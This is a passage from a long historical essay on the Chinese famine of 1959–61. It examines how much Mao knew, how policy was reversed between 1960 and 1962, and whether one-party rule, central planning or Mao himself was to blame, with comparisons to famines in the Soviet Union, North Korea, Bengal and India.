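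Dikötter (2010), in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, goes further and dismisses Mao's ignorance as largely a myth, at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. But his book is less categorical than this article. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, observes that the book's narrative chapters can plausibly be read as the story of leaders who were slow to grasp the scale of the disaster. Dikötter describes Mao as visibly shaken in October 1960 by reports from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about a million people had died. The book also uses no archives from Henan or Anhui, two of the worst-hit provinces.

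In *Tombstone*, Yang Jisheng describes a Mao surrounded by flatterers. According to a review reposted in *Book reviews* (Simeon, 2016), Zhou Enlai and others assured Mao that output had soared while it was collapsing. Yang also quotes Mao proposing that peasants go back to eating chaff and herbs for half the year, since things would improve after one to three years of hardship. Xujun Eberlein, quoted on the blog The Peking Duck, compares Yang's book with Dikötter's and complains that Dikötter's readers get the impression that Mao knew all along and either wanted people to starve or did not care. Yang's account is more believable because it shows Mao as both badly informed and callous. If he expected peasants to live on chaff for a while, hearing that they were hungry would not have greatly alarmed him.

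### The remark of 25 March 1959

Many writers treat one sentence as proof that Mao knew about the famine. At a party conference in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, he interrupted Li Xiannian's report on grain procurement with a series of comments. In the usual English translation, he said that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap, and that when food ran short it was "better to let half the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Dikötter and Zhou Xun quote the remark. O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls it irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it.

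Anthony Garnaut, who has compared the quotation with the Chinese minutes, objects that it leaves out Mao's demand, immediately before, that planners cut the country's 1,078 major industrial projects to 500. According to Garnaut, the "people" in the next sentences are a metaphor for projects, and Mao meant that if all the projects competed for the same steel and money, all would fail, so it was better to cancel half and supply the others properly. Philip Short, a biographer of Mao, has also criticised Dikötter and Zhou Xun for omitting the line about projects.

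Dikötter replied that he had never come across this metaphor and that it would be a strange choice during a famine, at a conference called to deal with a collapsing economy. Bernstein reads the sentence as exaggeration and compares it with Mao's casual talk of losing half the population in a nuclear war.

Garnaut's reading fits the words best. Spreading resources evenly is a problem for someone allocating steel among factories, and 500 is a little under half of 1,078. The Chinese is also vaguer than the translation, because the word for people appears only in the part about eating. It says roughly that if nobody eats their fill everybody dies, so it is better for half to die and half the people to eat their fill. So the remark is poor evidence that Mao accepted mass death, though using this image a few months after reading about Yunnan reflects badly on him.

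Mao's other comments that day were about actual grain and peasants, and they are more damaging. He called the shortfalls in procurement "terrible" in some respects and told every province to copy Henan and strike first. He added that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the harvest, a limit based on the risk of revolt rather than on how much food villages needed. In the 1959–60 season, collectors took 39.7 per cent of the crop, or 28 per cent after subtracting the grain sold back to the countryside. (Meng and colleagues' lower figure of 24 per cent covers only 19 provinces.) Mao did not specify which measure he meant, so it is unclear whether collectors exceeded his limit.

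Subordinates may also have taken Mao's famous sentence literally. Soon after the conference, someone in Jining prefecture, Shandong, put up a poster claiming that Mao had ordered that half the population be left to starve. Bernstein suggests that such talk encouraged officials to collect grain even when people would die as a result. One poster is weak evidence for this, but Mao's listeners could understand that he wanted more grain whether or not they took him literally.

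### Warnings explained away

The leaders repeatedly treated reports of hunger as evidence of misconduct by local officials. The April 1958 summary blamed local cadres for failing to discover shortages and sell back grain in time. It mentioned that they were afraid of being called rightists, but not that the centre's campaign had frightened them into collecting too much grain. The Yunnan report blamed cadres who had no "concern for the people". When Mao read about Xinyang in October 1960, he blamed class enemies and lower-level officials.

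In 1959 a few local officials told the centre that they were short of grain. According to a footnote by Fan and colleagues, the centre showed concern and asked the officials to find a solution themselves. Several months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had become worse. A leader reading this correspondence could conclude that the shortages had been local and brief, and blame any remaining hunger on peasants hiding grain, as Mao had been doing since the 1958 harvest.

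Ó Gráda argues that the leaders were guilty of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. China had no Soviet-style secret police to report independently on the provinces, so Beijing relied on regional leaders it could barely monitor. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao really knew what was happening. Liu Shaoqi learned how bad the situation was only when he returned to his home village in Hunan in 1961. Even the China specialists in the British embassy had no idea how bad it was.

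Mao's ignorance was culpable because he had caused much of it. He had punished the people most likely to inform him, and by the spring of 1959 he had read enough to know what questions to ask.

This account fits more of the evidence than the others do, partly because it is so flexible. Any report that reached Mao can be read as a warning, and his failure to act on it as a sign that he discounted it. The account would be wrong if, in the winter of 1959–60, Mao read and accepted a reliable estimate that deaths were in the millions. If a document showing this exists, it is probably in the party's central archive, which is closed to independent researchers. Since 2012 the provincial archives have also withdrawn most of the files that Zhou Xun used.

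### Not knowing and not acting

The three accounts lead to different expectations about what the centre would do, which the following table sets out.

| Account | Exports | Central relief | When policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders did not know | High, then a sudden stop | None at first, then fast | When credible news first arrives |
| They knew and carried on | High for as long as they need foreign goods | Little, even for provinces they know are starving | When the Leap becomes unsustainable or threatens their power |
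| They explained warnings away | High, with some reductions | Limited and left to local officials | When a report is too detailed to dismiss |

By September 1960 the leaders evidently knew that something was wrong with the harvest, even if they did not know how many people had died. Some provinces had begun that year to admit modest falls in output, and the centre lowered procurement slightly. Net exports fell by more than a third. The centre announced its policy of adjustment in September, a month before Mao received the Xinyang report on 24 October.

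Mao's reaction to the Xinyang report is evidence against the claim that he had known everything. If he had long been aware of deaths on this scale, a report about one prefecture should not have shaken him, and he would have had little reason to send investigators around the country. He may have reacted because two very bad harvests had made the Leap impossible to continue, and Xinyang gave him a convenient occasion. But the investigations produced a mass of evidence against his own policies, and it would have been strange for him to ask for it if he already knew what it would show.

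Grain transfers alone can't show whether better reports would have helped. Fan and colleagues compare provinces by how badly they suffered, regardless of what Beijing had heard about them. A more revealing test would compare provinces that Beijing had been credibly warned about, as it had about Yunnan in 1958, with equally hungry provinces that had hidden their condition. If the centre left more grain in the provinces it had been warned about, missing information probably caused the others' losses. If it treated both groups alike, better reports would not have helped.

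Without that comparison, Mao's responses to the information he did receive are the best guide to what better information could have achieved. He responded to specific numbers in October 1958, in the spring of 1959 and again in October 1960. An honest count of the dead in January 1960, before the deadliest months, might therefore have brought relief forward by most of a year. But on the first two occasions he only told officials to treat the peasants better and left procurement in place, and by the autumn of 1959 he had revived the policies that had produced those numbers.

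## How the policy was reversed between 1960 and 1962

The Chinese leadership dismantled most of the Great Leap Forward in about eighteen months, starting in November 1960. Mao remained chairman throughout, and China still had no free press or organised opposition to force a reversal. The news that changed policy came largely from people who had no harvest claims to defend, including party inspectors, grain shippers and Mao's own bodyguards.

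### Xinyang

Xinyang, a prefecture in southern Henan, was one of the province's main grain-growing areas. About a million people there, roughly one in eight, starved to death between October 1959 and April 1960. O'Neill writes in *The politics of death* that the local government took their food and forcibly stopped them from leaving.

In February 1960 the Central Control Commission, the party's disciplinary body, sent two department chiefs to investigate. By May they had concluded that 700,000 people had died, according to O'Neill's *'Xinyang was not the only place'*. They could report this because they answered to Beijing rather than to the Henan leadership. Wu Zhipu, the first secretary who had made Henan the showpiece of the Leap, later admitted to more than a million deaths.

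It is unclear why another five months passed before a report on Xinyang reached Mao in late October. Fear may have been one reason, even among senior investigators. Gao Hua (2000), in *大饑荒與四清運動的起源* ("The Great Famine and the origins of the Four Cleanups"), describes how Xu Zirong, a deputy minister of public security, came back from Xinyang and wept with his wife but did not dare to speak of it officially.

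Accounts of Mao's reaction differ. Bernstein describes him as deeply shocked. The Concord Review's *Great Famine* (2025) says he wrote a bland, dozen-word note asking Liu Shaoqi and Zhou Enlai to read the report that day and discuss what to do, and that he treated Xinyang as an isolated case. The note's brevity is weak evidence of indifference, particularly since Mao asked for action the same day. The central leadership relaxed its policy eight days later.

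### The emergency directive

The "adjustment" that the centre had announced in September had changed little. The planner Li Fuchun had proposed to "rectify" the economy, but Zhou softened the word to "adjust" to spare Mao's feelings. The centre also cut rations in September, setting the village standard at 180 kilograms of unmilled grain per person a year south of the Huai River and about 150 north of it, although many villages already had less.

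On 3 November 1960 the central leadership issued a twelve-point emergency directive. It condemned officials who seized property, inflated figures or used force, and it allowed peasants small private plots and household sidelines. But it kept the communal kitchens. Gao thinks keeping them greatly weakened the concession, presumably because a family that had to eat in the kitchen could make less use of a plot. On 14 November the leadership issued a second emergency directive, ordering the whole country to collect leaves, roots and stalks to eat.

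Provincial leaders told Beijing what it wanted to hear about the correction, as they had about the harvests. Anhui's leaders reported that the directive had made everyone jubilant and transformed farm work. Mao praised the confessions sent by other provincial leaders, who all said that the centre's policy had been right and that they had carried it out badly.

Mao blamed class enemies, and in January 1961 he told the Central Committee that the Communists had lost control of a third of the country to them. The party secretary of Baoding then went to the countryside and found that bad elements held all local power. Gao points out that poor peasants were starving alongside former landlords, so hunting for landlords could not feed anyone. Liu, Zhou and Deng Xiaoping, the party's general secretary, did not contradict Mao, but in practice they shelved the campaign against class enemies and worked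 on the food supply.

At the same January meeting Mao told officials to go to the villages and find out the facts. He also agreed to enlarge private plots from 5 to 7 per cent of commune land and to reopen rural markets.

### Grain for the towns

By the winter of 1960 the towns were running out of food. The party historian Luo Pinghan (2006), in *一九五八年至一九六二年粮食产销的几个问题* ("Several problems of grain production and sales, 1958–1962"), shows that in November the provinces delivered only 64 per cent of the grain they owed the central government. In the first days of December, daily shipments were half of what Beijing had demanded. The railways could have carried more, but the villages had no more to send, and some of the grain that cadres had reported did not exist.

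Zhou and Chen Yun, the economic planner whom Mao had humbled in 1958, took this problem to the leadership. Chen was better placed to speak than most critics of the Leap because he had stayed away from the Lushan conference, pleading illness, and so escaped the purge. He also asked specifically for grain imports, without asking Mao to admit that the Leap had failed.

Zhou had planned to import 1.2 or 1.5 million tons of grain (accounts differ). The centre raised the figure to 2.5 million and then, in March 1961, to 5 million. The first Australian grain had reached the port of Tianjin in January. Later that year Mao even approved Chen's proposal to buy American grain through France. The table uses Luo's figures. The share procured includes grain that the state later sold back to the villages.

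| Year | Harvest (million tons) | Share procured (%) | Exports (million tons) | Imports (million tons) | Grain eaten per villager (kg) | Grain eaten per townsperson (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 200 | 29.4 | 2.88 | 0.22 | 201 | 186 |
| 1959 | 170 | 39.7 | 4.16 | 0.00 | 183 | 201 |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 35.6 | 2.72 | 0.07 | 156 | 193 |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 27.4 | 1.36 | 5.81 | 154 | 180 |
| 1962 | 160 | 23.8 | 1.03 | 4.92 | 161 | 184 |

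Imports allowed the state to feed the towns while taking less grain from the villages. Between 1960 and 1961, procurement net of grain sold back fell by 5.1 million tons, while China went from net exports of about 2.7 million tons to net imports of almost 4.5 million, which more than made up for the fall in procurement. Taking less grain was also better relief than returning it. Zhou Feizhou, in *“三年自然灾害”时期我国省级政府对灾荒的反应和救助研究* (on how provincial governments responded to the famine), found that resold grain rarely reached the hungry in time.

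The government also reduced the number of people it had to feed. Chen proposed moving 20 million people out of the towns, and Liu supported him. Between January 1961 and June 1963 state employers shed 18.87 million workers, two-thirds of whom went back to villages. By Luo's figures, the smaller urban population saved about 6.9 million tons of grain by October 1963, and at the end of 1962 there were more farm workers than in 1957.

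Deaths fell sharply in 1961, although the average villager ate slightly less grain than in 1960. Grain was probably distributed more evenly, and families could again grow food that was not counted in the grain figures. Many of the weakest people had also died already.

Some places recovered late. In three prefectures of Shandong, officials counted 16,700 famine deaths in June 1961 and 35,600 in September, almost a year after the emergency directive. In Liaocheng, one of the three, 100,000 people had left to beg by October, and 985 had sold their children.

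### Leaders in the villages

After the Xinyang report, Mao sent his bodyguards to their home villages to tell him what they saw. Fan et al. infer that he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him the truth. The guards had no provincial record to protect, owed their positions to Mao personally, and could question relatives who had no reason to mislead them. Their reports from a few villages could show whether the official account was false, but not how large the famine was.

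Liu Shaoqi went to Hunan in April 1961, where he and his wife, Wang Guangmei, spent 44 days investigating his home district, according to Everyday Life in Maoist China's *Liu Shaoqi and Wang Guangmei investigate rural Hunan in 1961* (2015). After an earlier tour of the countryside in Hebei and Henan, he had told officials in Jiangsu in September 1958 that in a few years a third of the land would be enough for grain. In 1961 he stayed for weeks among people who knew him, which made it much harder for local cadres to control what he learned.

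Liu had evidence of the famine before this stay. In June 1960 he chaired a meeting that discussed oedema and "abnormal deaths", and he was receiving reports of disaster from all over the country. Fan and colleagues write that he grasped the extent of the famine only during the stay, but what he saw in Hunan probably gave him the conviction to act on what he had already read.

Liu also had more room to act by then, because Mao had withdrawn from daily business and left him in charge in Beijing. *From the Journal of S. V. Chervonenko, Record of Conversation* (Chervonenko, 1961) records Mao telling the Soviet ambassador on 26 December 1960 that he now had a smaller role in government. Liu could therefore change policy without first winning an argument with Mao.

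Leaders who visited the provinces did not always learn how bad the famine was. When the foreign minister, Chen Yi, came to eastern China and privately asked his old subordinates about it, none of them dared to tell him the truth. Hu Yaobang, the head of the Communist Youth League, learned more by travelling through Hunan and Anhui for 25 days in the autumn of 1961. Bernstein quotes Hu's conclusion that nobody could believe how awful things were without seeing them.

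The leaders' visits ended the communal kitchens. Zhou spent a week in Handan, in Hebei, and telephoned Mao on 7 May 1961 to recommend closing them. Mao circulated Zhou's report without giving an opinion. Liu and others pressed him at a conference in May and June, and he finally agreed that commune members could decide for themselves whether to take part. New commune rules drafted that spring also ended the free supply of food, confirmed the private plots and made the communes smaller.

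### What villagers did for themselves

Villagers hid grain, traded food on black markets and ate crops before they ripened. Officials in Shandong counted 160 mass raids on unripe crops in July and August 1960, and village cadres led at least 25 of them. In one Sichuan commune, people had stripped 39 per cent of the early maize fields by late July. Between September 1960 and January 1961, the Ministry of Public Security received reports of 30,000 group robberies of trains in 23 provinces, according to Bernstein.

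Liu Shigu's *從大水災到大饑荒* ("From great flood to great famine") describes how the government of Wuwei county, Anhui, organised villagers to leave during the flood of 1954. By 1959, new restrictions on movement had largely prevented villagers from using this traditional means of survival.

These actions pressured the state mainly by making its policies impossible to carry out. Collectors could not take maize that villagers had already eaten. Many kitchens had closed for lack of grain before the centre allowed it, so the leaders were partly accepting what had already happened. The train robberies also gave Beijing evidence of hunger that did not depend on harvest reports. But there is little sign that the leaders feared a general uprising. Chen Yun remarked that the Chinese people were so good that they did not think of rebelling even when starving to death.

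The party tolerated private vegetable growing, but villagers had less success when they challenged collective farming itself. By October 1961 two-thirds of the counties in Guizhou had begun to contract production to individual households. In Anhui the first secretary, Zeng Xisheng, supported a similar scheme, apparently out of guilt over the deaths in his province. The centre ordered Anhui to abandon it early in 1962, and Mao later rejected Chen's proposal to divide land among households.

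### The Seven Thousand Cadres Conference

From 11 January to 7 February 1962, more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing to review the Leap. Liu told them that peasants in Hunan called the disaster three parts natural and seven parts man-made. He had already used the phrase in May 1961, when he said natural disasters had been the main cause in some places, but the party's mistakes were in most places.

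Even three parts may overstate the role of natural disasters. Luo argues that they did contribute, noting that they affected more than 35 per cent of sown land in both 1960 and 1961. But by his own figures, the badly damaged area grew from 23 million hectares in 1960 to almost 27 million in 1961, while the harvest rose slightly and deaths fell sharply. Officials also had an incentive to exaggerate bad weather.

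Mao criticised himself briefly and took formal responsibility for the failure in the name of the central government. That was a real concession from a man who had answered Peng Dehuai's private letter with a purge. But the conference did not find that the party's general line had been wrong. Lin Biao, the new defence minister, praised Mao and passed over the failures of the Leap. Liu accepted many of Peng's criticisms but upheld the purge. Many party members in Jiangsu were angry when they learned of the outcome, and some called on the central leadership to clear Peng.

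Some leaders wanted to go further. Beijing's mayor, Peng Zhen, told a small group that leaving even 1 per cent of Mao's errors unexamined would harm the party. Chen Yun said that political life inside the party had become abnormal, and quoted an old saying about telling others only three-tenths of what one thinks. His remarks explained the famine as much as anything in the official report did, but he made them only to the delegation from Shaanxi province.

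In the summer of 1962 Liu reportedly told Mao that people had eaten each other and that history would hold the two of them responsible. Mao accused Liu of losing his nerve and asked what Liu would do after Mao was dead. These remarks come from later recollections, including those of Liu's son, so the exact words are uncertain. In August Mao put class struggle back at the centre of politics. Liu accepted this and asked only that it not disrupt the economic recovery, and Mao agreed.

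China kept the food policy and imported about 27 million tons of grain between 1961 and 1965, but the freedom to discuss the Leap did not last. Mao began a new campaign against class enemies in the countryside in 1963 and launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, partly to remove Liu. The party branded Liu a traitor, and he died under persecution in 1969.

### Who took the blame

In 1961 Liu oversaw the removal of the first secretaries of Henan, Shandong, Gansu and Qinghai, who moved to less important posts. Xu Ming's *吳芝圃與河南大躍進運動* ("Wu Zhipu and the Great Leap Forward in Henan", 1998) records that Wu Zhipu said at a meeting on Xinyang that he could never repay his debt to the fifty million people of Henan. Li Jingquan kept his post in Sichuan, although the province had continued to send grain elsewhere while its own people starved.

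Punishment fell mostly on lower officials. Wemheuer (2010), in *Dealing with Responsibility for the Great Leap Famine*, describes how the authorities made scapegoats of thousands of local cadres and prosecuted them. Many had beaten villagers or taken their last food, but under pressure from above. Xinyang's party chief, Lu Xianwen, at first kept his post and received a three-year sentence only in 1963. He later said that the provincial government had limited the punishments to protect itself.

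The centre also passed up a chance to protect villagers from such violence. In January 1961 it drafted rules under which cadres who beat people would be prosecuted and those who killed would be executed. Mao objected that the draft was too complicated and that some clauses might backfire. The final version required cadres to work and eat with the people and to be fair.

Officials blamed the famine on the weather when they spoke to townspeople, but in the villages, where people knew what the weather had been like, they admitted human mistakes and attributed them to local cadres. In Nanyang, a prefecture of Henan, this left peasants with a distrust of local officials that was still evident in interviews in 2021.

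### The party's later account

After August 1962 the party stopped mentioning human causes, and until 1978 the usual name for the famine was the "three years of natural disasters". The party cleared Peng Dehuai in 1978, four years after his death. Its 1981 resolution on its own history attributed the "serious difficulties" of 1959–61 mainly to the errors of the Leap and the campaign against right deviation. It also listed natural disasters and the Soviet government's cancellation of contracts as causes. Twenty years earlier, Liu had also blamed human error more than other causes. But the passage mentions only heavy losses to the country and the people, not that millions starved.

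In 2010 Dikötter wrote that historians could read party files that would have been unavailable ten years earlier. The provincial archives have since withdrawn many of those files, and the authorities have banned Yang Jisheng's *Tombstone* on the mainland.

Some survivors have made their own records. Guan Zhongcun (2007), in *不该遗忘的姓名与数字* ("Names and numbers that should not be forgotten"), lists the dead of one brigade in Feidong county, Anhui, where the famine orphaned him when he was about ten. He found the names of 381 people who had died, out of 868 in twelve production teams.

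Historians can still publish in Hong Kong about the famine. In 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong Press issued Yixin Chen's *When Food Became Scarce*, a Chinese-language study of how peasants survived, as a free e-book.

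## Whether one-party rule, central planning or Mao himself was to blame

China's leaders ended the famine while the party kept its monopoly on power, planners still ran the economy and Mao remained chairman. Historians and economists have nevertheless blamed each of the three, and which one was to blame affects what we can learn from the famine about other governments. If Mao was the cause, a one-party state is safe as long as it avoids such a leader. If planning was the cause, the danger largely passed when China restored markets after 1978. If one-party rule was the cause, an equally large mistake could happen again.

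### Sen's argument for elections and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen blames the political system. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he argues that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine.

He argues that famines are easy to prevent. They kill mainly the poorest people, so a government can usually stop one by giving those people an income to buy food, for example through paid public works. But rulers do not starve in famines, so they need some other reason to act. Elections and opposition parties give them one, because voters punish a government that lets people die. Newspapers tell both the voters and the government what is happening while there is still time to help.

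China had granaries and a rationing system, which gave it the means to prevent its famine. Sen argued that its policies went uncorrected for three years because it had no opposition parties, free press or multiparty elections. Mao came close to agreeing with part of this in January 1962, when he told officials that without democracy the leaders could not understand what was happening below them. But he meant freer discussion under the party's leadership, not elections.

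Sen contrasts China with India, which had famines under British rule until 1943 but no large one after independence in 1947, although its harvests failed badly several times. In *Food and Freedom*, Sen (1987) describes a drought in the western state of Maharashtra. In 1973 the state produced only about 49 kilograms of cereals per person, and supplies from elsewhere raised this to about 84. The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had about 155 kilograms per person that year. Yet the Sahel had a famine and Maharashtra largely avoided one, because the Indian authorities gave people paid work so that they could buy food. British officials had written the rules for such relief in the 1880s but often applied them too late. Sen argues that after independence no Indian government could neglect them without severe political damage.

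He does not claim that India generally served its poor better than China did. By the estimate he uses, the Chinese famine killed 29.5 million people. But India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that about 3.8 million more Indians died in 1985 than would have died at China's rate. At that pace, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in the famine.

That comparison extrapolates from a single year's gap, but the gap was large. Life expectancy in 1985 was 69 years in China and 56 in India. A free press and elections did much less for children who died a few at a time from malnutrition and disease, because such deaths, unlike mass starvation, usually do not make news. China's government had also been good at basic health care since the 1950s, and a health campaign could succeed without anyone telling Mao that he was wrong. Bianco (2016), in *Comparing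 the Soviet and Chinese Famines*, notes that measles killed 9 per cent of the people who caught it in 1950 and only 2 per cent in 1958.

### Famines in democracies

Critics of Sen most often cite the Indian state of Bihar, where a drought struck in 1966. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) quotes official records showing 1 extra death per thousand people that year and 3.5 in 1967. In a state of about 50 million people, that is roughly 50,000 deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967. Registration was poor, so the true toll could have been higher or much lower. Even the two-year total of 225,000 would be less than half a per cent of the population, while China lost 3.5 to 4.5 per cent.

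The politics of the Bihar famine are harder to reconcile with Sen's argument than its death toll is. India's central government at first refused to help because it considered the state government incompetent, although the same party ran both. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, which it lost, and the new government declared one. About 2.5 million tons of grain then reached the affected districts, half of what the state had requested, and most of it came from the United States. The election probably delayed relief, but it also brought in a government that had no past failure to hide.

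Plümper and Neumayer argue that such delays happen because people who are not hungry have to pay for relief, through taxes or higher food prices. Even an elected government may do nothing if the victims are few. A dictator can spend less by protecting only the people whose support he needs. In data on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000, famines killed people in democracies too, but fewer than in autocracies. China's government behaved much as their theory predicts when it guaranteed rations to the towns and left the villages with what remained.

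Malawi had a famine in 2002 despite several political parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) attributes it mainly to the weak state's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on. So a government can be willing to act against famine and still lack the means.

Sen's claim is also hard to disprove as he words it, because it covers only "substantial" famines in independent countries with a relatively free press. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) suggests that he chose these terms to rule out counter-examples. Myhrvold-Hanssen objects in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) that Sen never clearly defines a famine.

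A more modest version of the claim is well supported. In *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025), the famine researcher Alex de Waal compares famines with a yearly score for each country's freedom of expression. Very few famines occurred in countries with above-average scores. In the countries that Sen's critics have studied most, each famine that occurred in relatively free conditions killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988. Bihar would be another exception if its death records are right. Most of the remaining cases involved states too weak to act or minorities that the government was targeting.

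India's history may also help explain its record. The Bengal famine of 1943 made ending hunger a nationalist cause, according to *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food*, so the politicians who took power in 1947 had reasons beyond the next election to prevent another famine. But the Chinese Communists had also come to power promising to end starvation, and that promise did not protect villagers from famine in 1959.

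### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Another explanation is that central planning fails under any government. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Nobody can send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in important ways. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

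That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and in a market, prices provide that information. In Hayek's example, when a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of users economise, though hardly any know why.

This explains some of the Leap's damage to farming very well. Peasants across the country knew their land but no longer decided how to farm it. Officials ordered them to plough deep and plant close together, whatever their soil. According to Bianco, they often dug up to a metre down, and sometimes four or five metres. In Guizhou the trenches were so deep that farmers roped themselves together to avoid drowning, and some fields in Anhui produced nothing for several years afterwards.

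Hayek's argument explains much less about the false harvest figures. The size of a county's harvest is a single number that any honest clerk could have sent to Beijing. Provincial officials knew that grain was short but did not report it because doing so was dangerous. Nobody had been afraid to report the floods of 1954, and the same planning system had coped with them.

A free grain market would still have helped, because rising prices reveal a shortage even if every official is too frightened to report it. This is a different argument from Hayek's. However, rising prices do not feed people who cannot pay, as the Bengal famine showed.

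### Planning without a margin for error

Nancy Qian, one of the economists behind the study of inflexible procurement, makes a different argument against planning in Broadstreet's *A Tale of Two Famines*. Soviet and Chinese planners wanted to take everything peasants grew beyond what they needed to live and work. They did not know how much the land could produce, so they raised the quotas year after year to find out. This brought in more grain but left the peasants with no savings to draw on when output fell moderately.

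On this account, people can starve even when planners are told the truth and know local conditions well, because a slight error is enough if the state takes nearly all of the surplus. This also explains why the planned economy stopped producing famines in China after 1962, when the state took a smaller share and villages could build up stocks.

Meng and colleagues point out that over 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths, or at least 42 million of about 70 million, occurred in non-market economies. The publisher's description of Wemheuer's *Famine Politics in Maoist China and the Soviet Union* puts the share at 80 per cent for those two countries alone, though this may include famines in China before the Communists took power.

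These percentages are weaker evidence against planning than they look. China's famine alone accounts for more than half of the 42 million. All the non-market economies that Meng and colleagues name were also one-party states under a powerful leader, so the percentages cannot show which of these features did the harm.

### The Soviet Union, North Korea and Bengal

Comparing individual famines is more useful, because leaders and officials failed in different ways.

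| Famine | Who knew early | Who could say so | When relief came |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Villagers and provincial officials; the centre had partial warnings | Officials, in private and at great risk | Early 1961, more than a year after the failed harvest of 1959 |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | Villagers, Ukrainian leaders and Stalin | Ukrainian leaders, until Stalin purged them | Late and in small amounts |
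| North Korea, 1990s | Probably the leadership, which ran the ration system | Nobody inside the country | Foreign aid from 1995, much of it diverted |
| Bengal, 1943 | British officials and local journalists | Newspapers, within the limits of censorship | Autumn 1943, several months after mass deaths began |

Stalin forced Soviet peasants into collective farms from 1929 and paid for industry partly by exporting grain. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least six million people by most estimates. Soviet officials exaggerated harvests too, though Bianco thinks they did so less than officials in China. The main difference from China is that Stalin received explicit warnings. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao’s Famine*, which summarises three histories of the famines, some Ukrainian officials argued in the spring of 1932 that the republic needed its whole crop to feed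 itself. In July Stalin's government refused to lower Ukraine's grain quota. In January 1933 Stalin ordered Ukraine's borders sealed so that starving peasants could not leave, and deaths peaked that spring, about a year after the first appeals.

Graziosi (2016), in *Stalin's and Mao's Famines*, quotes Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government, insisting in 1932 that procurement plans be met even in the face of "the spectre of famine". The state exported 1.7 million tons of grain that year and almost as much the next. Graziosi argues that Stalin used hunger to regain control of the countryside, above all in Ukraine, and Bianco considers this probable. Other historians, including R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, have disputed that he intended the famine. Either way, better reports would not have saved the victims, because Stalin had the information and refused to act on it.

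Bianco blames Mao's incoherent policy and his refusal to admit mistakes, but does not think he meant to kill peasants. Nancy Qian traces the contrast with the Bolsheviks to each party's supporters. The Bolsheviks were a workers' party and could do without the peasants' support, while the Chinese Communists depended on it. This helps to explain why Mao's colleagues were so shaken in 1961. Qian also writes that the Chinese government acknowledged the famine almost immediately, but this is too generous, since it was still exporting grain in 1960.

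During an earlier Soviet famine under the same party, in 1921–22, Lenin admitted that people were starving and welcomed foreign aid, as Bianco notes. Millions still died, partly because Lenin's government had seized so much grain, but the episode shows that a Leninist party can acknowledge a disaster if its leader chooses to.

North Korea's famine began in the mid-1990s, after the country lost its cheap Soviet supplies and floods ruined its crops. The government was slow to admit the famine and even slower to ask for help. Once aid arrived, officials and the army took much of it, according to Plümper and Neumayer, and whole regions that mattered little to the regime received none. Several relief organisations left in protest.

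Meng and colleagues repeat the common estimate that two to three million North Koreans died, about a tenth of the population. The demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated 600,000 to one million, and the government admitted to about 220,000. Goodkind and West's range is more credible than the highest estimates, which depend partly on interviews with refugees, most of whom came from the badly hit north-east. If they are right, North Korea lost 3 to 5 per cent of its people, about the same share as China, without launching anything like the Great Leap Forward.

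About three million people died in the Bengal famine under British rule, during the war with Japan, although Bengal had no Leninist ruling party, planned economy or dictator. Sen, quoted by the journalist Amit Roy, says that the British censored Bengali newspapers because they feared that news of their military retreat would demoralise the population. They also chose not to declare a famine, because their own rules would then have obliged them to provide relief.

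In August 1943 a British-owned newspaper, The Statesman, published photographs of people starving in the streets of Calcutta. Criticism grew in India and London, and by the autumn a new viceroy had the army distributing food. This supports Sen's view of the press. But Britain's elections did not protect Bengal, because the people starving there could not vote in them.

### Differences within China

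China's provinces had the same ruling party, planning system and supreme leader, but Anhui starved while Heilongjiang's death rate stayed close to normal. The party and Mao therefore can't explain this difference by themselves.

But the plan affected some places more than others. Meng and colleagues find that how much grain a province could produce explains far more of the difference in deaths than how zealously it carried out the Leap, although their measures of zeal are crude. Village cadres and provincial leaders such as Li Jingquan also mattered. The cadres in Anhui who helped their neighbours hide grain did not face election, but they had to go on living among the people whose grain they collected, so they had some of the reasons an elected politician has to protect constituents.

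Differences over time are better evidence. The same party ruled from 1949 and controlled the grain trade from 1953, but China had no famine on this scale before 1958 or after 1962. Mao led the party throughout, until he died in 1976. During the Cultural Revolution, when he purged Liu Shaoqi and much of the leadership, his colleagues could restrain him no better than in 1959.

| Case | One-party rule | Planned economy | Leader nobody could overrule | Mass famine |
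|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1954–57 | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| China, 1959–61 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, 1966–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soviet Union after Stalin | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| North Korea, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bengal, 1943 | No | No | No | Yes |
| India after 1947 | No | Partly | No | No, though some smaller ones |

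A famine can happen without one-party rule, central planning or Mao, as one did in Bengal, and even all three together are not always enough to cause one. All three were present in China during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, but there was no famine. The food policies that the leadership had adopted to end the earlier famine were still largely in force, and they protected people from Mao's other mistakes.

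### How the three causes worked together

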